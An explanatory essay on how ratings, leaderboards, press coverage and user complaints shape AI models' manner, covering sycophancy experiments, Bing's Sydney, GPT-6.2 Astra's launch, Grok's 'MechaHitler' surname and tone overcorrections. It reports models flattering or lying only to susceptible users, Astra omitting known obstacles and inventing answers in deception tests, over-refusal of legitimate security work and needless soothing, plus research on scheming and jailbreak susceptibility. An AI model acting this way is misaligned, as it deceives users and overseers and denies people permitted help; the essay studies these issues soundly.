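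- Good advice for everyone: 980 × 0.8 + 20 × 0.4 = 792
- Harmful encouragement for everyone: 980 × 0 + 20 × 1 = 20
- Good advice for the 980, encouragement for the 20: 980 × 0.8 + 20 × 1 = 804

A model that flattered everyone would score very badly, but one that can tell the two groups of users apart scores highest by flattering only the 2% who reward it. Its conversations with the other 98% don't change, so they don't lower its score. In an A/B test, the harmful model would look like a 1.5% improvement.

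Mixing standard safety examples into the training data did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when they made up as much as 75% of the data. Having another model screen out harmful conversations before training worked better, but in the booking task the trained model then stopped lying about failed bookings and started talking users out of travelling. Standard tests for sycophancy often showed no change in the harmful models, and showed none at all when only 2% of users were susceptible.

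The simulation made it easier in some ways for the model to learn to target susceptible users. In the main experiment, those users' profiles suggested that they were gullible or overdependent, although the model also learned to target them without that hint. The models were small by current standards, and a commercial developer would combine user ratings with many other rewards. The effects were much milder in the nearest test on real users, Meta's experiment with "Love" reactions, which produced needless goodbyes and lower helpfulness. But that experiment reported averages over huge numbers of conversations, which make targeted behaviour hard to see.

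### A popularity contest for models

Ratings can also influence a model through public rankings, such as the website LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena). According to *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a visitor enters a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models and picks the more helpful one. The site turns these votes into scores similar to chess ratings. The paper warns that developers can end up fitting their models to the formats and topics that are popular on the site.

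In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick and advertised a score of 1417 on LMArena, which put it in second place. Meta had earned that score with an "experimental chat version" that people couldn't download. Its small print described this version as optimised for conversation, and it gave long, chatty answers full of emoji. When LMArena tested the released model, it came 32nd.

LMArena responded that Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was a model customised for human preference. It published more than 2,000 of the contests so people could judge the answers themselves, and changed its policies to require fairer and more reproducible entries.

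It also had a partial remedy for chattiness. Since 2024 LMArena had offered "style control", a ranking that estimates how much of a model's success comes from the look of its answers. The calculation resembles the one Sharma and colleagues used:

P(A beats B) = σ(strength of A − strength of B + effect of style differences)

The style differences are in length and in formatting such as headings, bold text and lists. Suppose a chatty model beats a plain one 60% of the time, so the total inside the brackets is about 0.41. If style accounts for 0.30 of that, the remaining 0.11 corresponds to a win rate of about 53%. LMArena later made the corrected ranking its default.

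With style control, the experimental Maverick fell only from second to fifth, so length and formatting explain a small part of its lead over the released model. The rest could have come from its friendlier tone, better answers, or both. Meta hasn't published how the two models' training differed, so the drop from second to 32nd can't be attributed to tone alone.

A developer can also benefit from testing many versions. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that Meta had privately tested 27 variants on the site before the Llama 4 launch. Even if 27 variants are equally good, their scores will differ by chance, and the highest-scoring one will look better than it is. If they also differ in manner, choosing the top scorer favors whatever manner voters like, even if nobody trained for it. The critics think some of the site's problems grew gradually out of design choices and concessions to large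 companies.

### From one session to the market

The longest experiment so far doesn't support the idea that people soon tire of flattery. If they did, developers who care about long-term customers would avoid it. The experiment, one of Ibrahim and colleagues' studies, lasted three weeks and had 1,364 participants. Most of them discussed personal matters every other day with a chatbot that agreed with them, stayed neutral or challenged them, while a control group used no chatbot.

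People with the agreeable chatbot found their conversations more helpful throughout than people with the neutral chatbot did, and their sense that it understood them grew. But they were slightly less satisfied with their real-world social interactions, at 5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale, although they spent about as much time with others. The difference is small, and the researchers had planned the measure as exploratory, so the result needs to be replicated. If it is real, a developer that tracked only satisfaction with the chatbot would have missed it.

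The three-week trial may also have been too short. Its chatbots kept no memory of earlier conversations, and the participants had agreed to keep coming back. None of the experiments here gave people a choice between paying for a flattering assistant and a blunt one. Saying you would use a chatbot again is free, so it is much weaker evidence than renewing a subscription.

Loud complaints about flattery, like those that followed the GPT-4o update, are still hard to reconcile with these ratings. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) found both complaints and approval in users' posts about ChatGPT. One user wrote, "It's really annoying, and I can't trust its evaluation." Others welcomed the validation, and some used it as a kind of therapy. Problems with trust came up in only about 1.29% of the discussions.

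Flattery probably wins approval partly because people often mistake it for an honest opinion, and so see no reason to object. Participants in experiments by Cheng and colleagues frequently described the flattering chatbot as "objective", "fair" or "honest". According to the preprint, they used such words about as often for the flattering version as for the critical one.

If this is right, complaints could remove the flattery that people can recognise while ratings continue to reward the rest. Something similar happened in the booking experiment, where screening stopped the obvious lie and a subtler manipulation replaced it. Nobody has shown that this has happened in a commercial assistant, but the possibility is a good reason not to assume that sycophancy has ended when public complaints stop.

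Cheng and colleagues conclude that market forces alone are unlikely to fix the problem, because the harmful behaviour also brings people back. That is probably too pessimistic about the crudest flattery, which OpenAI reduced substantially in GPT-5. The market may also split between assistants that flatter and assistants that don't. In the choice between three chatbots, 45.4% of people preferred one that didn't simply agree, and a company that uses an assistant to review contracts or code has a direct financial interest in hearing about mistakes. The pessimism seems more justified for personal advice, where users rarely find out whether the advice was good.

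### When approval is good evidence

Developers still have reason to consider approval. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) criticised research on sycophancy for measuring models' behaviour without measuring how people perceive it. A test that counts every kind word as a fault could make a model worse to use without making it more honest. Approval also contains information about accuracy. Sharma and colleagues instructed a model to endorse misconceptions, then used predicted approval to choose among its answers. The chosen answers were more truthful than the model's usual ones, but much less truthful than those a perfect judge would have chosen. On the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of the chosen answers still endorsed the false belief, compared with about 25% under the perfect judge.

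Approval is most informative when the person rating can check the answer. A programmer who has run the code knows whether it works, so their thumbs-up tells us more than a thumbs-up for a diagnosis the rater can't check. Timing matters for the same reason. In the simulated booking task, users rated the conversation before they could discover that the model had lied and they had no ticket. If they had rated it on the day of travel, the lie would have lowered their ratings.

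It also helps if the rater, like the people who laughed at the soggy-cereal screenshot, isn't the one being flattered. A developer can show conversations to independent raters, but they will know less about the user's situation, and persuasive nonsense will still fool some of them on hard questions.

The developer also has to look beyond the average. In the example with 1,000 users, the total score rises by 1.5% while the model harms 20 people. To find that harm, the developer would have to read the conversations where approval rose most and check what the model did to earn it.

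Users are usually the best judges of an assistant's manner. If they find a reply too long, too stiff or condescending, then for them it is. The low ratings for Naveed and Fain's objective assistant are useful for this reason. It was instructed to be respectful, but people still found it less respectful than the other versions. A developer could respond by making it agree more, which would probably raise the ratings and lower the accuracy. The developer could instead keep the assistant's judgements and change how it delivers them, then check both the ratings and the error rate before deciding that the new version is better.

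## How launch reviews and press stories reach the model

A newspaper column or a launch review can influence a model in several ways. Executives may read it and order a change. The developer may have let the reviewer try the model before release, while there was still time to alter it. Or the coverage may reach the model directly, through a web search or its training data.

### Bing and "Sydney"

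On 7 February 2023 Microsoft presented a new version of its search engine, Bing, with a chatbot built on OpenAI's technology. Within a week people were sharing screenshots of the chatbot's stranger conversations. TechSpot's *Microsoft is limiting Bing AI's responses so things don't get too weird* describes one in which a user asked where the new Avatar film was showing. The chatbot argued that the year was 2022 and scolded the user: "You have not been a good user".

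On 16 February the New York Times published a column by its technology columnist, Kevin Roose, about his two-hour conversation with the chatbot. The story also ran on the paper's front page. According to Fortune (2023), the chatbot told Roose that its name was really Sydney, that it wanted to escape the search engine, that it was in love with him, and that he was "not happily married". ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *NYT’s Kevin Roose receives disturbing chat from Bing ChatGPT; Microsoft announces changes* (2023) quotes Roose as saying that he had trouble sleeping afterwards.

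The next day Microsoft limited users to five turns per conversation and 50 per day, where a turn is one question and one reply. It explained that very long sessions tend to "confuse the underlying chat model", according to Engadget's *Microsoft limits Bing conversations to prevent disturbing chatbot responses*.

This explanation makes technical sense. A chatbot processes the conversation so far before writing each reply. After an hour of talk about secret wishes, most of its input is that talk, including its own odd answers, so the most likely continuation is more of the same. Clearing the conversation after five turns removes this material before it builds up. Clearing it also requires no retraining, so Microsoft could do it within a day.

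Microsoft did not say that the column had caused the cap, so the link is inferred from how well the two match, but the match is good. The cap fits Roose's two-hour conversation much better than the Avatar exchange, which it would not have prevented because that exchange went wrong in fewer than five turns. Users had also complained before. Mollman (2023) reports in *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’* that Sydney had rattled people months earlier, yet Microsoft launched the new Bing without the cap.

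The main rival explanation is that Microsoft had already seen the problem in its own data. Microsoft said in its announcement, quoted in Windows Central's *Microsoft limits Bing AI chatbot to just 5 messages per topic*, that the vast majority of people found their answer within five turns and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. Someone must have studied long chats to produce those figures, and the cap was an easy decision because few users would notice it. The column may therefore have determined the timing of Microsoft's response more than its content. Saving money is a less likely motive, because Microsoft began relaxing the limit so soon.

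Some users had liked Sydney and complained that the restricted chatbot was bland. Five days after imposing the caps, Microsoft raised them to six turns per conversation and 60 per day, according to Search Engine Land's *Bing limits chat sessions*. It planned to go to 100 per day soon after. The complaints probably helped, though Microsoft had said from the start that it would consider raising the caps as it got feedback.

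In March 2023 Microsoft also let users choose between a creative, a balanced and a precise style. On 17 February, the day of the cap, Fortune (2023) cited a New York Times report that Microsoft was already experimenting with ways to customise the chatbot's tone. The protest by Sydney's fans against the cap therefore can't have given Microsoft the idea, although it may have made the feature seem more urgent.

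### Early testers and GPT-6.2 Astra

Microsoft had to respond to Roose publicly after launch. Developers try to avoid this by giving reviewers, programmers and researchers early access to new models. If these testers find a fault, the developer may still have time to fix it before their reviews come out on launch day.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents it as a model for the hardest professional projects that gives better results with fewer output tokens, the word fragments a model writes and customers pay for. Independent tests largely supported these claims. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis gave Astra 62 points in its overall index, second to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 with 65, and found that Astra cost about 15% as much per task.

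Several early testers hated GPT-6.2, according to *跑分狂飙，实测翻车，刚发的GPT-6.2暴露了OpenAI的软肋* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology site GeekPark (极客公园). Eight minutes after the launch, the entrepreneur Matt Shumer called the model basically unusable. Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor who is usually patient with new models, found it unstable, odd and hard to steer. Dan Shipper, founder of the media company Every, thought the push for brevity had made its writing obscure, and that it often stopped halfway through a programming job.

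The most detailed complaint was a long essay by the developer Theo Browne on why he hated Astra. Three of his examples concern its manner as a colleague:

- He asked it to build a new level for the game Outer Wilds. It worked for two hours and then stopped to ask him about an internal temporary file whose name no human could have understood.
- He asked why some of his files were slow to load. Astra wrote four paragraphs about how a package manager stores its data. Browne gave the problem to Claude Opus 5.5, which told him in one sentence that his disk was slow.
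- He put a plea for the simplest possible language in the system prompt, and the jargon continued.

He also asked Astra to improve a version of the TypeScript compiler, a programming tool, that he was having models rewrite in another language. Astra ran for seven days without improving the compiler, and its attempts to shrink it made it 56% slower. After he told Astra not to work on size, it ran for another four days and submitted nothing.

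新智元's *OpenAI翻车！GPT-6.2 Astra被批“史上最差”，内部员工连夜弃用* (2026) reports that Browne called Astra OpenAI's worst model release ever, although he also called it an excellent reviewer that caught problems other models missed, and world-class at 3D work and games. One of its designs was saving him $25,000 a month. 爱范儿 was more sympathetic, and described the model as a little hard done by in the title of its review, *GPT-6.2 Astra 刚发布即遭大量差评，实测后我觉得它有点冤* (2026).

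Fewer people had independently reached this view than the number of hostile articles suggests. The two Chinese reports of bad reviews, by 极客公园 and 新智元, both rely heavily on Browne and Shumer. A developer that counted negative headlines worldwide would count the same few early testers many times.

### What OpenAI changed before the launch

The clearest change came from an early tester that studies biological risks, SecureBio. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) states that SecureBio got access on 26 October and sent preliminary findings four days later. One early variant, with OpenAI's separate biological filters switched off, rarely refused requests in SecureBio's test of screening evasion. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused them all. The variants with the public product's full safeguards had refused throughout, so the fault was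 in a backup layer.

SecureBio received updated versions on 6 November, so the model's readiness to refuse changed within about a week. This is strictly a matched link, because the account comes from the tester rather than the developer, but there is little reason to doubt it. SecureBio's complaint was unusually easy to act on because OpenAI could run the same requests again and count the refusals, whereas a test for whether an explanation would annoy Theo Browne would be much harder to write.

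The record is vaguer for the complaints about manner. Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI said the company had made substantial changes in the three to four days before launch, and that he believed some reviewers had missed them (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). He didn't say that testers' complaints had prompted those changes, though this is quite plausible.

The dates partly support his defence. Browne's compiler trial lasted eleven days, and his essay came out at the launch. If the important changes came in the last four days before it, at least seven days of the trial must have used an older version. OpenAI was selling Astra for long projects, and nobody can test a week-long project on a version that is four days old.

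But the late changes evidently didn't solve the problem. Ten days after the launch, when anyone with a suitable subscription could use the final version, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that feedback was still mostly negative. He judged the model highly intelligent and very unwise (Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*). The early reviews may have influenced later opinions, but paying users were somewhat less susceptible because they could see the model's work for themselves.

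### The promise to be "nice to work with"

On launch day, Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI had "more work ahead of us on making the models nice to work with" and would prioritise this in upcoming releases, in a post that Mowshowitz reproduces. Altman didn't mention the reviews, but the timestamps encoded in X's post IDs show that he wrote about two and a half hours after Browne had posted about the compiler. His promise also draws the same contrast as the reviewers did, between a very able model and an unpleasant colleague. The matching timing and content link the reviews to a promise, but they don't show that the reviews changed a model.

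OpenAI had reasons of its own to be dissatisfied. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on the day of the launch, has a section on "blocker deception". In these tests a coding task runs into an obstacle, such as a missing file, and the question is whether the model admits this in its final response. 极客公园 reports the results:

| Test | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Left a known obstacle out of the final response | 11.09% | 22.28% |
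| Made up an answer when the search tool failed | 7.58% | 23.00% |

OpenAI must have run these tests before the reviews came out, so it already knew that Astra had got worse at reporting on its own work. It has also acted on internal findings without pressure from reviewers. In September it cancelled the release of an earlier model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model didn't meet safety standards, according to the New York Times report summarised in *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026).

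OpenAI may also have had informal evidence from its own staff. 新智元 cites unnamed sources who said that the company's engineers had given up Astra for everyday work and were using Sol Ultrafast, a faster version of the cheaper model released alongside Astra. The engineers may simply have wanted the speed, but if they also found Astra tiresome, Altman could have learned that from them without hearing it from Browne.

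Still, the tests explain the promise less well than they seem to, because they measure a different fault from the one reviewers complained about. A report that says "Done, everything works" and leaves out the missing file is misleading, but it is short, clear and pleasant to read. Browne's complaint about the game level was nearly the opposite, because Astra had stopped and told him about an obstacle, but in terms he couldn't understand. "Nice to work with" describes what bothered the reviewers but doesn't cover omitted obstacles.

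The reviews therefore probably explain the wording and timing of Altman's promise, but OpenAI may well have wanted to improve the model's reports before the reviews came out. This matters because a model trained only to write reports that reviewers like could learn to write smoother summaries and leave out even more.

The fix may also conflict with the low cost OpenAI was selling. Astra's cost per task was less than a third of its predecessor's, partly because it wrote less. If training rewards short outputs, a model could well learn to drop the linking words and explanations that human readers need, which would fit Shipper's complaint about brevity. OpenAI hasn't confirmed this. If it's correct, a more readable Astra would need more tokens and cost more to run.

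### Whose complaints arrive early

OpenAI had nearly 200 early-access partners for GPT-5.5, according to NeuronFeed. When it launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it gave access first to businesses and security partners, and left out most paying subscribers on launch day. Altman apologised for a "messy" rollout, according to The AI Downside's *OpenAI Launched GPT-6 Astra to Headlines, Not to Paying Users* (2026). The best-known critics of GPT-6.2 Astra were a business professor, the founder of a media company and two people who build software. All four use AI far more, and for harder work, than most people.

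That was a sensible group for this model, because at launch OpenAI offered it in ChatGPT Work, in the programming tool Codex and to developers, but not in the ordinary ChatGPT chat window. But the system card reports a fault that none of the four seems to have complained about. The model's score on a mental health benchmark fell from 58.7% to 53.3% because it hurried to an answer and didn't ask enough about the person's situation. A programmer testing a compiler has no reason to notice this, and may even prefer a model that asks fewer questions. Altman's promise covers "upcoming releases", and if some of those models reach the ordinary chat window, programmers' tastes will have helped shape how they talk to people in distress.

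Professional users don't all want the same thing either. Browne, a game designer, was furious when the model stopped to ask him something. But the research firm SemiAnalysis, which Mowshowitz quotes, reported that Astra scored 37.6% on the alignment part of a benchmark called GDPx, four times the previous best. The firm attributed much of the gain to healthcare and insurance tasks in which the model asked permission before acting and didn't leak personal data. An insurer would probably pay for a model that asks first, but is much less likely than a game designer to publish an essay about it.

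Early testers and users can push the same trait in opposite directions. According to the system card highlights in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI adjusted when Astra refuses high-risk requests after seeing that the model had become easier to trick into answering them. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models before release, had needed only half as many queries as before to break the model's defences against cyber misuse. However, 极客公园 reports that the share of legitimate security tasks on which the model was usable also fell, from 90.7% to 78.1%, and that users soon complained about blocked work. Both the institute and the users had identified a real problem. OpenAI had to decide whether it was worse to allow misuse or to block legitimate work, and before the launch it had heard from the testers who could judge the risk of misuse.

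### When the model reads its own coverage

In the cases described so far, coverage reached the model through a person. In July 2025, users of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, found a case in which the model had apparently read the coverage directly.

In early July 2025, Grok posted antisemitic comments on X and called itself "MechaHitler". Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) was one of many reports on the incident, and people on X turned the name into a joke. A few days later xAI released Grok 4. On 13 July a user reported that Grok 4 Heavy, the $300-a-month version, answered "Hitler" when people asked for its surname. According to Tech Issues Today, some people guessed that the model was repeating public discussion of the earlier incident.

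xAI soon gave much the same explanation, in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces. Grok has no surname, so it searched the internet for one, and its searches "picked up a viral meme where it called itself 'MechaHitler'". The sequence has four steps:

1. Grok produces something outrageous.
2. Journalists and users write about it, and the joke spreads.
3. Someone asks Grok about itself, and it searches the web because it has no answer of its own.
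4. The joke is among the results, and Grok repeats it as a fact.

Reports of the surname answer then add more pages that link Grok with Hitler, so the next search is even more likely to find one. This can happen without anyone intending it or any developer reading a review.

The statement also described a similar case. When a user asked "What do you think?", Grok reasoned that an AI has no opinions but that it was made by xAI, and searched for what the company or Musk had said on the subject. Both questions asked Grok about itself, and it looked for the answers in what other people had published, using a meme for its surname and its maker's public remarks for its views.

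xAI changed Grok's system prompt and published the new text. Willison thought the most relevant addition was a line that began "Responses must stem from your independent analysis". The Decoder (2025) treats the change as a response to criticism, which seems right, since it came two days after the surname answers began to circulate. That complaints led to the prompt edit is very likely. The claim that a meme led to the surname rests on xAI's word. xAI could check what Grok had searched for and outsiders could not, but blaming the internet was also more comfortable than blaming the training. Other changes to Grok's persona had more deliberate causes, which belong with the demand for edgier chatbots.

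Text that a model finds in a search has limited influence because it affects one answer and a developer can tell the model to ignore it. The influence of text the model has learned from is harder to remove.

### Coverage as training data

One of the users who spotted Grok's surname blamed "hyperstition", the idea that a story can become true when enough people repeat it. This could plausibly happen with AI models because some of the internet text they learn from describes how AI systems behave. If much of that text shows AI systems lying and scheming, a model writing as "an AI assistant" may predict that the assistant lies and schemes.

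Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this by training four models from scratch. Each had 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and learned from about 550 billion tokens of text. The models differed only in what they read about AI:

- One read ordinary internet text.
- One read the same kind of text after a filter had removed most discussion of AI, along with stories about evil machines such as HAL 9000.
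- One read ordinary text plus millions of invented documents in which AI systems behave badly.
- One read ordinary text plus millions of invented documents in which AI systems face the same temptations and behave well.

The invented documents included news articles, research papers and science fiction, and made up about 1% of the training text. The researchers then gave the models multiple-choice questions about what an AI should do in a difficult situation. In one, an AI is designing its successor and can make the new model loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own. Some questions covered the same scenarios as the invented documents, while others came from textbooks and had no matching documents.

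| What the model read about AI | Bad choices, scenarios covered by the documents | Bad choices, new scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary internet text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra stories of AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Extra stories of AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The gap between the top two rows is the most relevant to press coverage because it shows the effect of what people actually wrote about AI. Training on that writing made the model choose badly more often. But the filter removed fiction, safety research and journalism together, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the effect came from the press, and science fiction may have contributed more than journalism.

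Surprisingly, the extra bad stories raised the rate by only six points on familiar scenarios and not at all on new ones. The good stories had a much larger effect, which carried over to situations the documents had never described. This may be because ordinary text already contained many stories about wicked machines, so a few million more taught the model little, while stories of an AI that is tempted and behaves well were rare.

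These figures come from models that had only learned to continue text. The researchers then gave all four the same post-training, which included safety examples, and tested them with a system prompt that asked for helpful, honest and harmless answers. The model trained on ordinary text still chose badly 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the one trained on good stories. The model trained on additional bad stories also did better than the ordinary model. The researchers suggest that a fault is easier to train out of a model that has seen clear examples of it. However, some other ways of adding bad stories did make a model worse after post-training.

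Nobody has yet shown that reviews calling a model cold make its successors colder, and these results are weak evidence that a bad launch review will make the next model worse. The training text contained an average of about 2,800 invented documents for each of 2,671 scenarios. A scandal as big as Sydney might well produce that many articles, but it is one scandal, and a review of Astra's prose style will produce far fewer. The questions were about power, deception and shutdown, with some on sycophancy, and didn't measure whether a model became warmer, funnier or more long-winded.

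This influence is also slow. A news story can affect a search within hours, but it can enter training only when a developer collects new text. It will then affect any model that learns from that text, including models from competitors that had nothing to do with the story. A company can't withdraw articles about a fault it has fixed.

A developer can, however, add text of its own. Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit by adding the good stories only in the last 10% of this early training, and scores on standard tests of ability fell by at most four percentage points. Anthropic does something similar when it trains Claude on synthetic documents that fit its constitution. A developer that dislikes how the internet describes its model can thus write a few million descriptions it prefers, more than any reviewer can write.

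## How complaints about tone lead to corrections, overcorrections and settings

Most complaints about a model's personality concern small habits, such as repeating a stock phrase or starting every reply with the user's name. A single instance is harmless, so people tend to complain only after seeing a habit many times, and by then the next model may already be in training. Developers act on many of these complaints but sometimes overcorrect, and a change that satisfies the people who complained can irritate people who had been content.

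### Telling calm people to calm down

Early in 2026 GPT-5.2 Instant, then ChatGPT's most-used model, often soothed people who didn't need it. Entrepreneur's *ChatGPT’s New Update Will ‘Reduce the Cringe’ Factor* reports that users on Reddit felt "infantilized" by reminders to "take a breath" and "stop spiraling" when they just wanted information, and that some cancelled their subscriptions. On 3 March OpenAI replaced the model with GPT-5.3 Instant. The company wrote on X, "We heard your feedback loud and clear" (reproduced in TechRadar's *‘We heard your feedback loud and clear’*, 2026).

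The launch announcement, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026), concedes that GPT-5.2's tone could feel "cringe" and that the model made unwarranted assumptions about people's emotions. It also compares answers from the two models. When someone asked for help with trajectory calculations for long-distance archery, GPT-5.2 gave a long explanation of what it couldn't do before giving the physics. GPT-5.3 asked about the bow, the arrow and the distance, and gave a formula. When someone asked why they couldn't find love in San Francisco, GPT-5.2 began by assuring them that they weren't broken, a sentence that GPT-5.3 left out.

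OpenAI stated this link itself, and the example it gave is stronger evidence than the phrase "user feedback" alone. The company singled out "Stop. Take a breath.", which is almost exactly what people had quoted on Reddit. A thumbs-down contains no words, so someone at the company had probably read those complaints or very similar comments.

The fix was narrower than the announcement suggests. GPT-5.3's answer about dating still reassured the user three times. It began with the statement that there usually isn't anything wrong with people in this position, later added "You might not be the problem", and near the end ruled out a personal failure. It also offered "a sharper take" if the user wanted one. Thirteen days later OpenAI updated the model again to reduce "teaser-style phrasing", and gave "If you want…" as an example. Both models' sample answers in the earlier announcement contain that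 phrase. OpenAI apparently chose the examples with preachiness in mind and overlooked this other habit.

The soothing tone may itself have been a correction. In October 2025 OpenAI trained GPT-5 Instant, with guidance from mental health experts, to recognise signs of distress and de-escalate. Samaa TV's *OpenAI finally fixes ChatGPT's annoying calm down tone* connects the cautious manner with lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had harmed people's mental health. In the forum post *Strange Repetitive Behavior and Conversation Drift Observed in GPT-5.1*, a user of the next model describes saying, as a figure of speech, that they thought they were going crazy because they couldn't find something. According to the user, ChatGPT began its replies with "you are not going crazy" for the next six hours, whatever the request. It is plausible that the October training led to this excessive reassurance,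 but the only evidence is the order of events and the similar purpose.

An invented example shows why a model that is good at noticing distress can still annoy many people. Suppose 50 out of 10,000 conversations are with someone in distress. The model recognises 45 of them but wrongly detects distress in 3% of the other 9,950, which is about 300. So about 87% of its soothing replies go to people who didn't need them. The developer then makes the model less sensitive to signs of distress, and false alarms fall to 100 while recognised cases fall to 38. Most of the complaints stop, but seven more people in distress get an ordinary answer. Those seven are unlikely to complain, because they don't know that the earlier version would have recognised their distress.

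GPT-5.3 Instant did worse than its predecessor on OpenAI's offline tests about self-harm, which is consistent with this kind of trade-off. The Decoder's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.3 Instant for smoother everyday conversations and better search* also points to trade-offs in the model's safety results. The change of tone may not have caused the worse results, because OpenAI changed much else in the same release. But a company that judged the release by the number of complaints would have missed them.

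A company that relies on complaints to adjust a model's tone would hear mostly from people who complain in a language its staff read. OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT could still sound stilted or overly literal in Japanese and Korean, which is a more basic fault of tone than an irritating English catchphrase.

### Seven changes in five months

GPT-5.3 Instant was one of at least seven changes that OpenAI made to the style of its main chat model in the first half of 2026:

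| Date | Model | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 22 January | GPT-5.2 Instant | More conversational, through an edit to the system prompt |
| 10 February | GPT-5.2 Instant | More measured and grounded |
| 3 March | GPT-5.3 Instant | Less preaching, fewer refusals and caveats |
| 16 March | GPT-5.3 Instant | Fewer teasers at the end of answers |
| 5 May | GPT-5.5 Instant | Tighter answers, fewer emoji and needless questions |
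| 28 May | GPT-5.5 Instant | Easier to read, fewer long or bullet-heavy answers |
| Late June | GPT-5.5 Instant | "More fun to talk to" |

Some of these changes were small. Altman called the February one "not a huge change", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT update improves response style and quality* (2026). In May, Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026) reported that the new model avoided unnecessary follow-up questions and cluttered formatting. OpenAI promised in *GPT‑5.5 Instant* that the shorter answers would keep their warmth. 9to5Mac's *OpenAI just updated how ChatGPT’s most-used model works, again details here* covers the model's later adjustments. Gangwar (2026) explains in *OpenAI is making GPT-5.5 Instant 'more fun' to talk to* that the June version was meant to be more conversational and better at understanding the goal behind a question.

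The table lists a conversational model in January, a measured one in February and a fun one in June. Most of the changes in the table concern different traits, and an assistant can be measured, use few emoji and still be fun. The table is therefore better evidence that OpenAI adjusts the tone often than that it keeps reversing itself. Frequent adjustment is also a problem for users, who have to get used to each new manner. OpenAI acknowledged this in March, when it said it wanted ChatGPT's personality to stay more consistent across updates.

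A real overcorrection requires the same trait to go from too much to too little. This happened with people's names.

### The disappearing names

Users first objected to ChatGPT's use of their names in April 2025. NDTV's *ChatGPT's creepy behaviour irks users* describes people who said the chatbot had addressed them by name when they had never told it their names. Nick Donbos, a developer, wrote, "Insanely creepy. I hate it." In September 2026, users complained more about repetition, because ChatGPT had started putting some users' names at the beginning of nearly every response.

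OpenAI brought GPT-6 to ordinary chats on 7 October. A version of GPT-6.2 followed around 24 November, according to Levytam (2026), in *OpenAI Brings GPT-6.2 to ChatGPT's Main Chat Tab*. Soon afterwards, a user on X reported that ChatGPT knew their name but hadn't used it in six conversations. Keverenge describes a case in which the chatbot used generic pet names even though it remembered the user's preferred nickname. In December, Justin Bleuel of OpenAI announced a fix. He wrote that the company had asked the previous model to use names less often, and "we, admittedly, overcorrected!"

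The fix has a stated link to the user's complaint, since Bleuel thanked the user on X for raising the problem. The link between the September complaints and the original instruction is slightly weaker. It is a matched link, though a very good match, because Bleuel confirmed that OpenAI had told a model to use names less but didn't say why.

Without his post, outsiders would have known much less. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* for late September and October list even a new payment method in Vietnam, but nothing about names. Other changes of tone have probably gone unannounced too, and some complaints that seem to have been ignored may have had an effect that outsiders couldn't identify.

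The instruction may have gone too far because OpenAI changed the underlying model. ChatGPT told some users that it had instructions not to use their names unless they asked. Chatbots' descriptions of their own instructions are unreliable, but this one fits Bleuel's account. Levytam lists better instruction following among the improvements in GPT-6.2. A line such as "use names sparingly" could therefore have produced occasional names in one model and none in a model that follows instructions more closely. OpenAI hasn't confirmed this, but it would mean that a correction can become too strong without anyone rewriting it.

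### Why a correction overshoots

Delay can also cause overshooting, even if the developer measures the fault perfectly. In a simple invented model, x is the error in a release's use of names. At 1 the model uses them far too often, at 0 it gets them right, and at −1 it uses them far too little. The developer trains each release while the complaints about the current one are still coming in, so it has to rely on the complaints about the release before. It takes the current model and subtracts k times that older error:

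next x = current x − k × previous x

The first two releases both have an error of 1, because the second was already in training when people complained about the first. What happens next depends on k, the strength of the correction:

| Release | k = 1 | k = 0.5 | k = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 4 | −1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 5 | −1 | −0.25 | 0.31 |
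| 6 | 0 | −0.25 | 0.19 |
| 7 | 1 | −0.13 | 0.11 |

With k = 1, the developer tries to remove the whole fault at once, and release 3 is exactly right. But the developer prepares release 4 using complaints about release 2, so it subtracts another full point and the names disappear. Users then complain that the names are missing, and because of the same delay, the developer adds too many back, so the cycle never settles. With k = 0.25, the error shrinks steadily and never changes sign.

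The boundary between the two kinds of behaviour is k = 0.25. If the error changes by a constant factor r with each release, then r² = r − k, so r = (1 ± √(1 − 4k))/2. When k is 0.25 or less, both values of r are positive and below 1, and the error fades without overshooting. When k is above 0.25, the formula contains the square root of a negative number, which means the error swings from one side to the other. Each release multiplies the size of the swings by √k, so they shrink if k is below 1, continue forever at the same size if k equals 1, and grow if k is larger.

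If the developer could respond to the current release, subtracting the whole error would bring it to zero. This is an argument for correcting tone through the system prompt, where an edit takes hours and people can react to it before the next one. It is also an argument for small steps in training, but these are hard to defend in public. At k = 0.25, half of the original fault remains in release 4, after two corrections. The people who complained would reasonably conclude that nobody had listened, so public pressure tends to favour a large k.

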